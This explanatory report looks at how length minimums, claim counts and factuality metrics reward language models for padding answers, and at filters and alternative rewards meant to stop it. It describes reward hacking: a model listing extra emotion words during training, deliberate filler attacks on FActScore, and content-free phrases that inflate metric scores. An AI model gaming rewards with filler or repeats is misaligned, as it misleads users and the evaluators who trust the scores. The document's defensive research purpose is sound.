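A model might accept that loss because of how the reward is calculated. An answer that uses a quarter of the available length earns 0.25, plus 1 if it is correct. An answer that fills the whole space earns 1 even if it never reaches a conclusion. Filling the space therefore earns more on average whenever the model's chance of solving the problem in the shorter answer is below 75%. The other reward stops increasing with length at the halfway point, so a model gains nothing by continuing until the software cuts it off. The truncation rate shows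 that the linear reward made answers too long, but not how much of the extra text was repetition rather than real work.

### Connecting a graph

Connecting m nodes takes at least m − 1 edges, because the nodes start as m separate pieces and each edge can join at most two pieces into one.

Suppose an article names six entities: a museum, its architect, its city, a sponsor, a visiting minister and a rival museum. The user wants only the relations that the article states, which are that the architect designed the museum and that the museum is in the city. These two edges connect three of the entities and leave the other three isolated. If the designer requires a connected graph with all six entities, the model has to add three more edges. It can always write that the sponsor, the minister and the rival are each "mentioned with" the museum, but these links, though true, give the user almost no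 information.

| Graph | Pieces | Precision if any true link counts | Precision against the wanted relations | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six entities, two real relations | 4 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| The same, plus three vague links | 1 | 5/5 | 2/5 | 2/2 |
| Two entities, one real relation | 1 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/2 |

The second row is the graph version of a forced slot. Even a perfect model can't score more than 2/5 against the list of wanted relations, though it would score full marks with a checker that accepts any true link. The problem gets worse when an article names many entities but states few relations between them. With 20 entities and eight stated relations, precision against the wanted relations can't exceed 8/19, or 42%.

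The last row shows the other way to meet the requirement, which is to leave out entities until one edge connects those that remain. This graph is connected and has perfect precision, but it omits four entities and one of the two relations. A graph with one node also counts as connected, so if the rule doesn't require any edges, it can reward a single entity even though it was intended to prevent nearly empty graphs.

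Leaving out entities is sometimes legitimate. In this example, the model could keep just the architect, the museum and the city, and report both relations without any filler. That is the best answer if the user only wanted relations, but it misses half the entities if the user also wanted a complete list of them. A designer can prevent omissions by fixing the set of nodes in advance, but then the model has to add the vague links.

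A soft connectivity reward, like the one in *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, creates the same incentive to add filler, but in smaller steps, because each edge that joins two pieces of the graph earns credit whether or not the link is informative. In a reasoning graph, a filler edge would mark one step as depending on another when the dependence is weak or absent.

A reward for joining the separate pieces of a graph still limits the amount of filler. Repeating an edge doesn't join anything, and once the graph is in one piece, further edges add no reward. If a graph starts with four pieces, at most three vague links can raise the reward, whereas a reward for the number of edges would increase with every extra link.

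*AutoGraph-R1* (2025) trains language models to build knowledge graphs. Its Llama models produced repetitive triples (a triple is one edge, written as a subject, a relation and an object), and the researchers added a repetition penalty. This shows that models can fill a graph with repeats, but it isn't evidence about connectivity rules, because repeating a triple doesn't make a graph more connected.

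The claim that vague links fill the gap therefore rests on the argument above, not on measurement. Barali and Paudel's method for lists would be a good way to test it. Researchers could have a model build graphs from the same documents with and without a connectivity rule, then count how many of the added edges state a relation the user wanted. They would also need to count missing entities, since a model could satisfy the rule by leaving out nodes instead of adding vague links.

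## Can duplicates and obvious items be removed before counting?

A count of claims, words or list entries can reward repeats, unlike a connectivity rule. One fix is to remove duplicates and obvious statements before scoring and counting what remains.

### Three ways to score a repeat

Suppose an answer contains three distinct true claims, three rewordings of those claims, and two false claims. A scorer can credit the rewordings as correct, leave them out of the count, or mark them as errors.

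| Treatment of repeats | Precision | Precision after one more repeat | F1@K with K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit them | 6/8 = 0.75 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Drop them | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Charge them | 3/8 = 0.375 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 0.375 |

Repeats lower the score only if they are penalized, but a penalty also affects some good writing. A long answer with 20 true claims might end by restating the five most important ones, and penalizing those would lower its precision from 1 to 0.80. The model would also be penalized for duplicates that the extractor created, like the overlapping claims about Longwood House. Dropping repeats before counting avoids both problems.

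Suppose an answer must contain at least eight claims, and it has eight, three of which are repeats. It passes if the program counts the claims before removing repeats, but fails if the program removes them first. The worst combination is to drop repeats from the precision score but count them toward the minimum, because an answer with three true claims and five rewordings of them would then meet the minimum with perfect precision.

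The same choice affects a soft minimum. With FActScore's default penalty, the example scores 0.58 if the program counts the three rewordings and 0.22 if it removes them first.

### Dropped repeats cost nothing

If a scorer only ignores repeats, training doesn't discourage a model from producing them. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *AffectGPT-R1* when they trained a model to name the emotions of people in video clips. The model could use any words, so the scoring program had to recognize different words for the same emotion. It reduced "happier" to "happy", merged "joyful" with "happy", and then grouped the remaining words using five emotion wheels, which are charts that place specific emotions under broader ones. The reward was the F1 score between the model's groups and the annotators' groups, averaged over the five wheels.

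During training, the model began to produce long lists of emotion words. Lian and colleagues explain that synonyms didn't affect the score, while any extra word might match one of the annotators' labels. The lists took longer to generate and were harder to read.

To stop this, they multiplied the score by a penalty whenever the model gave more words than the annotators had. They tried three penalties, where m is the number of labels from the annotators and n is the number of words from the model: 1/(n − m + 1), m/n, and log m/log n. Under these penalties, a nine-word answer to a clip with three labels would keep 14%, 33%, and 50% of its score, respectively.

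All three versions of the penalty stopped the overlong lists. The model's test score was 68.39 without a penalty and, from the strictest version to the mildest, 67.44, 67.79 and 68.05 with one, so the penalties lowered the score by less than one point. The strictest version also caused what the researchers call reward degradation, so they recommend the other two. However, the logarithmic version gives zero to any answer with two or more words if the annotators gave only one label, because log m is then 0.

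These methods penalize every extra word, even a correct emotion that the annotators missed. They also require knowing how many labels the right answer has, which nobody knows for an open question such as a request for a biography.

### How CORE selects claims

CORE, the filter that Jiang and colleagues built, needs no answer key. It runs between the extractor and the verifier, so it can be added to FActScore, SAFE or similar metrics.

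CORE first tests whether any claim entails another, meaning that the second must be true whenever the first is. "Michael Collins was the command module pilot on Apollo 11" entails "Michael Collins was a pilot", so verifying the first also verifies the second. A small language model trained to recognize entailment compares every pair of claims in both directions. If either claim entails the other, CORE can keep only one of them. A biography with 43 claims requires 1,806 comparisons, but the model is small enough that this takes little compute.

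CORE then gives each claim a weight and looks for the compatible set with the greatest total. This is an integer programme, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Let x be 1 for a claim that CORE keeps and 0 for one that it drops. The problem is to

maximize w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N,

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or claim j entails claim i.

To guard against mistakes by the extractor, CORE also requires that at least a set share of the claims it keeps follow from the sentences they came from.

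The weights are how CORE deals with obvious statements. Someone first writes a list of "bleached" claims that are likely to be true of anything in the domain, or has a language model write it. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues use nine: the subject is a person, breathes, exists, is a name, is unique, is famous, has some abilities, is known to somebody, and is a star. The weight of a claim c is

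w(c) = −log P(c | obvious claims).

A claim that is almost certain given the list has a weight near 0, and the weight rises as the claim becomes less likely. A second small model estimates the claim's probability from each obvious claim separately, and CORE uses the highest estimate. CORE also subtracts a small constant from every weight, so the most predictable claims have negative weights and would lower the total if included.

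The verifier then checks only the selected claims, and precision is the share it finds supported. The weights determine which claims are selected, but every selected claim counts equally.

### A selection worked by hand

The probabilities in this example are invented. An answer about Michael Collins, who was born in Rome, contains five claims.

| Claim | True? | Probability given the obvious claims | Weight |
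|---|---|---|---|
| A. He is a person | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| B. He was a pilot | Yes | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| C. He was the command module pilot on Apollo 11 | Yes | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| D. He piloted Apollo 11's command module | Yes | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| E. He was born in Paris | No | 0.01 | 4.61 |

C and D have the same meaning, and both entail B. B, C, D and E all entail A. CORE can therefore keep E and one of B, C and D. The totals are 7.61 for B and E, 11.52 for C and E, and 10.82 for D and E, so CORE keeps C and E. The subtracted constant doesn't change the choice, since all three sets have two claims.

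Four of the five claims are true, so precision without CORE is 0.80. With CORE it is 0.50, because only two of the claims are informative and one of those is false. Adding twenty more versions of "he was a pilot" would raise ordinary precision to 0.96 but leave the CORE score unchanged, provided the entailment model detected them all.

The weights lead CORE to check the most informative claim. If every claim had a weight of 1, the three pairs would tie, and CORE might choose B and check only whether Collins was a pilot, leaving the more specific claim about Apollo 11 unchecked.

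They also limit guessing by listing every alternative. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the statement that a coin lands heads and tails, which an extractor splits into "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails". One of those must be right, so precision could be 50%. The combined statement is less probable than the two parts taken independently, so it has a greater weight than the two parts together. CORE therefore keeps the combined statement, which is false, and precision is 0.

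### Attack and defence

To test CORE, Jiang and colleagues trained models to write filler. They wrote example biographies of two kinds by hand, one full of obvious statements and one that repeated easy facts, and had a model generate many more of each. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and the much weaker GPT-2 on them. After this training, the models wrote filler when simply asked for a biography.

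The table shows Mistral's precision without CORE, followed by its precision with CORE.

| Subject and base metric | Ordinary answers | Obvious answers | Repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% → 49.6% | 83.0% → 36.2% | 78.0% → 21.9% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% → 61.3% | 84.8% → 29.6% | 80.6% → 14.5% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% → 79.7% | 88.7% → 40.4% | 87.9% → 26.4% |
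| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% → 78.3% | 86.7% → 53.7% | 84.9% → 32.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% → 71.3% | 83.6% → 4.2% | 87.3% → 1.8% |

Both kinds of filler outscored ordinary answers in every row without CORE, but ordinary answers always scored highest with it. GPT-2's obvious biographies scored 82.2% on FActScore without CORE, well above Mistral's ordinary ones, but only 0.7% with it. Its repetitive biographies scored only 35.4% even without CORE. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model must know at least one true fact about a person before it can raise its score by repeating it.

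In another test, the researchers added errors to good biographies and tried to restore their scores with filler. They extracted the supported claims from each biography, used GPT-3.5 to make about half of them false, and had GPT-4o merge the claims into a new text. They then appended obvious or repetitive sentences. Adding fewer than ten repetitive sentences gave the altered biographies a higher FActScore than the clean ones. With CORE, their scores stayed fairly stable and never exceeded those of the clean versions.

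These results are good evidence that CORE stops the filler it was designed for. But the filler in the test was similar to CORE's list of obvious claims. Sample sentences for the obvious biographies include statements that the subject exists, breathes and has certain abilities, and all three ideas are on that list. The test doesn't show how CORE would perform against filler its designers hadn't anticipated.

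CORE's effect on ordinary answers also varies by subject. It lowered precision by less than two points in culture and geography, but by 12.1 points in medicine. The base metric, SAFE, doesn't seem to be the main reason, because precision fell by only 0.4 points on a set of biographies also scored with SAFE. Medical answers may contain more true background statements, which CORE should remove if they are padding but keep if patients need them. Jiang and colleagues judged CORE by how it changed the scores and didn't ask people to check individual removals, so the results can't separate these cases.

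The medical row also shows that filtering is less useful where filler gains little. Before filtering, obvious answers scored only 0.2 points more than ordinary ones, and repetitive answers 3.9 points more. On biographies, obvious answers gained 29 points and repetitive answers 24. Filler raises scores most where ordinary answers have low precision, so a filter that lowers the scores of ordinary medical answers by 12 points is harder to justify than one that lowers those of ordinary biographies by four.

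### Deduplication in later metrics

*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) used CORE to remove duplicate claims from ordinary biographies written by 12 models. The paper mainly studied claims that make no sense alone, such as "He was a director". Adding the missing context makes these claims easier to check, but it can repeat the same background facts across many of them.

With plain splitting, CORE reduced the average number of claims per biography from 43.5 to 24.0, while precision, measured by FActScore, fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%. The drop was presumably small because the duplicates included false claims as well as true ones. In text written to exploit the score, the duplicates are mostly true, so removing them lowers precision sharply.

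A count-based score changes much more. These averages imply about 14 supported claims per biography before filtering and eight after, which would lower F1@K from roughly 0.45 to 0.35 with K = 20. A designer who adds a filter therefore has to reset K, or any fixed minimum, using filtered counts. Otherwise, an average biography that easily met a minimum of 30 claims before filtering would fail it afterwards.

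The largest fall in FActScore, from 44.6% to 40.9%, came from rewriting each sentence to include its context before splitting it. This produced repeated background claims, and CORE didn't remove them all. In a Vicuna-7B biography of Dr. Dre, several claims equivalent to "Dr. Dre was a rapper" remained because their wording differed slightly.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) also removes duplicates that arise during extraction. It represents a claim as a triple plus any qualifiers, such as a date or place, and scores each part as a separate unit. If a sentence says that Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two competitions there, TriQua may extract both wins and attach the fact that he played for Corinthians to each. That makes four units from three pieces of information, so TriQua counts the repeated unit only once.

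Liu and colleagues tested how much this helps on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, which people had already checked fact by fact. The table compares TriQua's scores with the human scores. Lower error and higher correlation are better.

| Model used for extraction and checking | Average error, repeats counted once | Average error, repeats counted separately | Correlation, once | Correlation, separately |
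|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.082 | 0.088 | 0.898 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.892 | 0.885 |
| GLM-5 | 0.081 | 0.086 | 0.905 | 0.894 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.079 | 0.082 | 0.908 | 0.902 |

Deduplication helped with all five models, but it reduced the average error by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. The biographies weren't written to exploit a metric, so the test shows that counting repeats once makes ordinary scores slightly more accurate, but not how well TriQua would withstand padding. TriQua also merges repeated units without an entailment test like CORE's, so a model might get around deduplication by rewording.

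### Paraphrases that survive, and real claims that don't

The Dr. Dre example matters more if a model has an incentive to find such wordings. Suppose the entailment model fails to link one pair of paraphrases in ten, at random. If an answer contains 20 versions of the same fact, CORE will typically keep two or three of them. It selects the compatible set with the greatest total weight, so it tends to keep versions that the entailment model failed to link.

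The model receives no penalty for the other 17 or 18 versions. It can write many paraphrases, have most of them removed and still gain from the few that remain, much as AffectGPT-R1's model could list extra emotion words without penalty. Penalizing detected repeats would remove the gain from this strategy, but it would also penalize useful summaries again.

Jiang and colleagues scored Mistral's ordinary biographies with three entailment models, and the scores correlated at 0.98 or higher, so the choice of model makes little difference on ordinary text. But all three could miss the same unusual paraphrases, and the comparison didn't include text written to fool the models.

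A correct entailment judgment can also remove useful evidence. Suppose a biography correctly states that an actor won an award but gives the year as 1996 instead of 1997. The claim that she won it in 1996 entails the claim that she won it and is less predictable, so CORE keeps only the dated claim and counts an error. The score gives no credit for the award itself, which is the more important fact. This may explain part of the fall in ordinary precision, because CORE keeps the more specific of overlapping claims, and specific claims are more likely to be wrong.

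The list of obvious claims can hide errors too. It includes "is famous", which is false for most people. If a model calls an obscure person famous, CORE removes the claim as uninformative before the verifier can count it as an error.

### Filler that is neither repeated nor obvious

A claim can be hard to predict and still be useless. A model that knows when Collins was born and died could write that he was alive on 1 January 1960, on 1 January 1961, and so on for about 90 years. CORE should keep all of these claims, because none entails another and none is certain just because he was a person. Each would then count as much as the claim about Apollo 11. Using the weights in the final score as well as in the selection would reduce the credit for these claims, but would not remove it.

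The weight is even less effective against off-topic claims. Facts about immigration law don't follow from "Leon Wildes is a person", so they look highly informative. Jiang and colleagues describe an optional version that multiplies each weight by a relevance judgment of 0 or 1. This addresses the problem but relies on a language model to recognize relevance, as the relevance term in Meta's reward does.

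A longer list of obvious claims could cover some of these cases. For Diego Suarez, it could include the claim that garden designers design gardens. But a system that answers open questions would need a new list for almost every subject, and a list written by a language model would remove only the filler that the model happened to list.

Grounded padding raises a different problem because its entries are the wrong kind of thing. A designer could catch "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL" by adding "receipts have totals" to the list of obvious items. That wouldn't work for the job ad that asked for Java, Python and Redux when the user wanted skills other than tools, because those entries are real, distinct and informative about the job. A filter can reject them only by comparing them with the user's instruction.

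### Phrases with no content

Filtering items beforehand doesn't fix a verifier that accepts meaningless text. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that score whether a summary agrees with its source document. They looked for word pairs common in high-scoring summaries and built the phrase "the document discusses" from them. They also wrote a sentence stating that the summary entails information in the document.

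Neither phrase contains any information about the subject. Yet when the researchers submitted one of them in place of the summary, four of the six metrics scored it more than 0.2 higher on average than the original summary. Appending a phrase to a real summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors did. In one example chosen to illustrate the effect, an added sentence raised AlignScore's rating of a claim about the PlayStation 4 from 0.33 to 0.76.

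Ramprasad and Wallace found a similar effect when they appended random sentences from the source to summaries containing errors. Scores on most of the metrics rose, often by as much as they did when errors were corrected. The added sentences are a form of grounded padding, because they are accurate but fix none of the errors.

A prompt asking GPT-4o-mini to judge consistency was the method most resistant to the added phrases, which barely changed its scores. But it sometimes relied on prior knowledge instead of the source. It scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source was accurate, and in 3.1% when the source contradicted well-known facts.

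The study tested scores for whole summaries, so it doesn't show that a claim-by-claim metric would accept these phrases. A good extractor might discard them because they make no claim about the subject. But SummaC, one of the metrics that failed, is based on entailment models, and CORE uses such models for both of its tests. Nobody seems to have checked whether an added phrase could make CORE treat a repeated claim as new or an obvious one as informative.

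### Has anyone trained a model with these filters?

No published work appears to have used CORE, or a close equivalent, as part of a training reward. Jiang and colleagues trained their attack models to imitate filler and applied CORE only after training, so the models could not learn which kinds of filler it misses.

Most factuality rewards used in training don't remove duplicates or obvious items before counting. Repeating a true claim raises a reward like Meta's but doesn't change an all-or-nothing reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* rewards both truthfulness and coverage of a checklist. Under its formal definition, repeating a fact doesn't improve coverage, but a true paraphrase counted as a separate claim still raises the share of true claims.

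The closest approach is FORK, a reward proposed in *Eat Your Precision* (2026). It splits an answer into units and defines precision as the share that are both necessary and factually correct. It combines precision with recall, measured as weighted coverage of a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to that question should contain. Unnecessary units stay in the denominator, so filler lowers precision instead of being dropped from the count. If the grader judged the three rewordings in the opening example unnecessary, precision would be 0.375.

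FORK's test is broader than CORE's because its grader can reject paraphrases, off-topic facts and the 90 dates on which Collins was alive. But a language model judges what is necessary, and a mistaken rejection counts against the answer as much as a false claim does. Training a model on the same questions with CORE, with FORK and with neither would show which kinds of filler each removes and which the model learns to write instead.

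## What can replace a fixed minimum?

Filters such as CORE remove filler after a model has written it. Designers can also change the rule that made filler worthwhile by accepting short answers, rewarding answers that cover the facts the user wanted, or rewarding outputs that are useful in a later task.

### Letting a short list be valid

The simplest fix for a list is to leave out the minimum, which returns a model to its ordinary error rate. Barali and Paudel also tested three fixes that keep a number in the prompt or schema. In the table, k is 3 or 5. Over-count rates cover only documents with fewer than k true items, while the other columns cover all documents.

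| Condition | Lists that over-count | True items missed | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 17.0% | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Minimum shown | 55.4% | 18.2% | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Minimum shown, plus "fewer is fine" | 31.0% | 24.3% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| "Up to k" in the instruction | 42.7% | 20.0% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 8.6% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% | 0.45 | 0.59 |

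The "fewer is fine" repair leaves the minimum in the schema and adds a line telling the model to list all available items if the document has fewer than k. On average, this more than offset the extra length caused by the minimum, making lists 0.77 entries shorter than with no count. But models also missed more true items, so the line seems to make them more cautious in general.

The effect varied between models. Gemma 4 31B's over-count rate fell from 62.5% to 16.0%, and it missed no more true items than it did without a count. Olmo 3.1 32B over-counted in only 18.7% of cases but missed 34.6% of true items, three times its usual share. Qwen3.5-27B still over-counted in 42.2% of cases, compared with 23.1% without a count. Four of the hosted models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V3.2, also still listed more entries than they did without a count. A developer who adds the line therefore has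 to test it on the model they are using.

The "N/A" repair is for software that needs a list of at least k entries. The decoder still enforces the minimum, but the prompt tells the model to write "N/A" when information is missing. Half the lists still had surplus entries, although the models could have put "N/A" in every forced slot. The two smallest models rarely used "N/A", like the open-weight models that ignored "insufficient evidence" in Usman's experiment. Ministral 3 14B's over-count rate fell from 97.2% to 24.3%, but the share of true items it missed rose from 9.9% to 29.4%, probably because it wrote "N/A" where real items belonged.

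The "N/A" option worked much better with a minimum of one, the usual minimum in public schemas. On documents with no true items, it reduced the share of lists with a false entry from 82.4% to 30.0%, slightly below the 34.9% seen when no count was required.

The "up to k" wording has the best F1 even though it raises the over-count rate, because that rate treats a list with one surplus entry the same as a list with ten. With "up to k", more lists had a few surplus entries, but fewer had many, and the average surplus fell from 2.41 entries to 1.58. About 70% of that fall came from Qwen3.5-2B, which lists far too many items without a limit. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B wrote slightly more surplus entries with this wording and missed more true items. "Up to k" is therefore mainly useful for models that write very long lists. Because it also sets a maximum, models leave out true items when the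 developer sets k too low.

### Why an automatic retry is a second minimum

Many software libraries check a model's reply against the schema and, if the reply fails, send it back to the model with the error message. If the schema contains a minimum, a short list fails this check even when it is correct.

Barali and Paudel sent short lists back once in this way. For documents with too few items, the table shows how often these lists over-counted before and after the retry.

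| Model | Before the retry | After the retry |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 14.0% | 78.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.5% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | 44.0% |

A retry acts as a second minimum because it applies only to lists that are too short. If an email contains one request and the schema requires three entries, a list padded to three passes the check. The correct list with one entry fails, and the error message repeats the requirement. The retry therefore adds pressure to pad only when the model has returned fewer entries than the minimum, and most of those lists contain no surplus entries.

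Qwen3.5-9B had to redo 639 of its about 1,014 replies to documents with too few items. The retry raised the over-count rate for those 639 from 10.0% to 69.0%, which adds about 37 percentage points to the rate for all 1,014. After one retry, 73% of the redone lists reached the minimum. If a second retry had the same effect, about 7% of the original short lists would still be below the minimum.

A developer can avoid padding by retrying only when the reply is malformed and accepting a well-formed list of any length. Adding "fewer is fine" to the error message might also help, but Barali and Paudel didn't test it.

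### Rewarding coverage of the wanted facts

Accepting short answers removes the pressure to pad, but it gives a model no incentive to look for more information. In training, a designer still needs a reward that scores nearly empty answers below fuller ones. One option is to count how many of the wanted facts an answer contains, which requires a list of those facts.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a method from Baidu, builds a checklist for each training question from facts that the model already knows:

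1. The untrained model answers the question eight times, with random sampling to vary the answers.
2. A second model splits the answers into claims.
3. A third model compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or undecided.
4. A language model goes through the supported claims and removes duplicates and unimportant ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, this reduced about 38 supported claims per question to a checklist of 11.

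During training, a checking model compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent, contradictory or missing. Checklist recall is the share of all items that are marked consistent. Checklist precision is the same share with missing items excluded. A separate truthfulness score averages another model's ratings of every claim in the answer, including claims that aren't on the checklist. In the researchers' preferred version, truthfulness has a weight of 1/2 and the two checklist scores have 1/4 each. Smaller terms cover writing quality, format and length.

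The earlier example, with five uncertain wanted facts and almost risk-free filler, shows how this reward works. Suppose the checklist contains the five wanted facts, a wrong attempt contradicts its item, and the truthfulness model rates every claim at its real chance of being correct. The last column omits the smaller terms.

| Answer | Count-based recall (K = 20) | Checklist recall | Weighted reward |
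|---|---|---|---|
| Five wanted claims | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Five wanted claims and 15 filler claims | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 20 filler claims | 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 |

Filler doesn't change checklist recall, but it raises the truthfulness score, so the padded answer gets a higher reward than the honest one. With these weights, a model could even raise its reward from 0.70 to 0.76 by replacing its four least certain facts with filler.

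To stop this, the designer has to penalize unnecessary claims. The length penalty in this method starts only above 850 tokens, so fifteen short sentences would usually avoid it. The FORK reward from *Eat Your Precision* comes closer because it counts unnecessary claims in the denominator of precision. If a designer combined this precision with checklist recall in an ordinary F1 score, the padded answer would get 0.28 and the unpadded one 0.70.

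The Baidu researchers also tested a version of the truthfulness score that happens to remove most of the gain from filler. It rates only claims that aren't on the checklist, and gives full marks if there are none. In the example, the honest answer would score 0.85 and the padded one slightly less. A different weakness is that an empty answer earns 0.50, because it also has no claims outside the checklist. Models trained with this version did slightly worse on most measures. On the difficult Factory questions, for instance, a judge preferred their answers to those of the untrained model 56.2% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the standard version. The researchers blame gaps in the checklist, which cause the noisy truthfulness model to rate correct facts as if they were new. They didn't count filler under either version.

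### Does paying for coverage work better than paying for quantity?

The Baidu team compared its reward with two others, FActScore alone and FActScore combined with the number of claims, by training the same 14-billion-parameter model with each. The table shows the results on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. Count-based recall uses K = 64, and the win rate is against the starting model.

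| Reward | Precision | Count-based recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.760 | 0.403 | – |
| FActScore | 0.780 | 0.406 | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 0.757 | 0.652 | 70.3% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.783 | 0.668 | 79.3% |

The checklist reward produced slightly more supported claims and higher precision than the reward that counted supported claims. The advantage was less clear on Factory, where F1@64 was 0.242 with the checklist and 0.247 with the claim count. None of these measures compares the answers with an independent list of the facts they should contain, so the results don't show that the checklist reduced filler.

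Tests that removed parts of the reward show why it needs both coverage and truthfulness. Training the base version of Qwen2.5-14B on the checklist scores alone slightly lowered precision on questions about Wikipedia topics, from 0.435 to 0.424. Training on truthfulness alone raised precision to 0.724, but count-based recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369 as the model went back to giving fewer facts.

One of the published answers suggests that filler can survive this training. Asked about the lawyer Amal Clooney, the trained model wrote a much longer answer than before and added specific details, such as the case of the Al Jazeera journalists detained in Egypt. It also wrote that she often speaks at international forums and is associated with multiple charities, which would be true of many prominent lawyers. The researchers present the answer as an improvement in recall and precision. One example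 isn't enough to tell how common such sentences are.

### What a checklist costs and misses

Preparing the checklists and checking models for about 13,000 questions took around 20 hours on four H100 AI chips. Calculating the rewards then took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore, which had to search for evidence each time. Over an ordinary training run, the preparation therefore saves more time than it takes, but it is harder to justify for a question that a user asks only once.

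The checklist leaves out anything missing from the model's eight attempts, anything Wikipedia didn't support, and anything the filter removed as unimportant. A correct fact outside the list can raise only the truthfulness score, so it earns reward the same way filler does. If the truthfulness model assigns lower confidence to an obscure fact than to a platitude, the obscure fact earns less.

The checking model also makes mistakes. In the researchers' tests, it was right on 73 of 81 English cases and 129 of 147 Chinese ones. One benefit of using facts from the model's own answers is that the reward mostly depends on content the model has already shown it can produce. A checklist written by an outside expert might cover more, but it could also encourage guessing.

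### Rewarding use

A designer can test whether an output is useful for a later task, which avoids having to list the facts it should contain. *AutoGraph-R1* (Tsang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) does this for knowledge graphs. It starts with a question whose answer is known and retrieves the relevant part of the graph. A language model then judges whether the answer follows from that part, and the reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

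In the museum example, answering a question about who designed the museum requires the edge between the museum and its architect. An empty graph lacks that edge, so the task needs no separate rule against empty graphs. The vague "mentioned with" links don't help answer the question, so they get no credit.

Training on this reward also made the graphs more accurate. On one set of multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-3B's precision, the share of its edges that the source text supported, rose from 83.5% to 95.9%, and its recall rose from 79.3% to 96.3%. But the higher precision doesn't rule out filler, because a "mentioned with" link would count as supported.

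*MMKG-R1*, published in October 2026, extends this approach to documents with text, images and tables. A 4-billion-parameter model extracts facts from each source without seeing the question, and a larger model then judges the evidence retrieved from a graph of those facts. The reward is 0 if the evidence can't support an answer, 0.5 if it is sufficient but the extracted facts have a gap or contradiction, and 1 if the facts alone lead clearly to the answer.

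This signal can miss serious errors. Suppose a graph records the right revenue for a company but the wrong profit. A search for the company's profit can still find the original chart through the revenue entry, and the answering model then reads the correct profit from the chart. The answer is correct, but a search for the company by its profit would fail. A graph can also support a correct answer to one question while leaving out most of the document.

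The researchers therefore added a quality judgement for individual sources. A judge model compares an extraction with its source, without seeing the question, and scores it 1 if it contains no serious errors and covers the main information, and 0 otherwise. To save computation, the program runs this check only when all four candidate graphs for a question have tied at 0.5 or at 1, and then on at most one source.

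Removing the quality judgement lowered the accuracy of answers based on the graphs. Also merging the 0.5 and 1 levels generally lowered accuracy further. The model trained without the quality judgement kept fewer facts per source and produced more invalid or empty outputs. This fits the idea that a reward for answering one question encourages small graphs, while the judgement of main content encourages larger ones. The researchers didn't check how many of the extra facts were useful.

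The full method was more accurate than both an untrained extractor and one trained on the correctness of final answers in all nine combinations of test set and search method. Its lead over the better of the two ranged from 0.2 to 4.2 percentage points. The percentages for the test set with the smallest lead are consistent with a total of 465 questions, which would make that lead a single question.

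### Comparing the three on four tests

A replacement for a fixed minimum should penalize empty outputs without rewarding filler or penalizing truthful short answers. It should also rely only on reference data that can be obtained.

| Approach | Does an empty output lose? | Does filler gain? | Is a truthful short answer safe? | Reference data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting short lists | No | No | Yes, unless a retry rejects it | None |
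| Checklist and truthfulness | Yes | Yes, through the truthfulness score | Only if it covers the checklist | Verified facts for each question |
| Use and source quality (MMKG-R1) | Yes | Rarely | Yes, unless the source has nothing to extract | Questions with answers and sources |

Accepting short lists suits a finished extraction system, because the developer has no answer key for new documents. It isn't enough for training, because a nearly empty answer could still score best.

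A checklist protects a brief answer that contains the essential facts, but not an honest admission of ignorance. If the model recalled some facts in its eight earlier attempts, answering "I don't know" covers none of them and gets zero for recall. Whether that is desirable depends on how reliably the model can recall the facts.

In MMKG-R1, true but useless facts neither help answer the question nor count as serious errors, but they could lower the reward by crowding better evidence out of the limited search results. But on a page with nothing worth extracting, such as a decorative image, filler scores higher than an empty extraction. The empty extraction gets zero for usability in a graph, while any valid entry gets full marks on that component. This case should rarely arise in training, because all the training sources contain evidence for a question, but it could affect how the model later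 handles blank or irrelevant pages.

### Setting a different minimum for each input

A checklist effectively sets a separate target for each question, since a question with four essential facts gets four items. Word and list minimums can vary too. Wu and colleagues had a second model estimate a suitable length for each writing request, and Lian and colleagues used the number of labels annotators had given each video clip.

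For lists, a designer should set the minimum at the low end of such an estimate. The model can still list every item it finds if the minimum is too low, but a minimum that is too high forces it to fill slots for which it has no real items.

Models sometimes list too many items even when the prompt doesn't set a number, so the length of such a list is not a safe estimate of how many items there are to extract. If the list is too long, using its length as the minimum for a second attempt would require the model to repeat the error.

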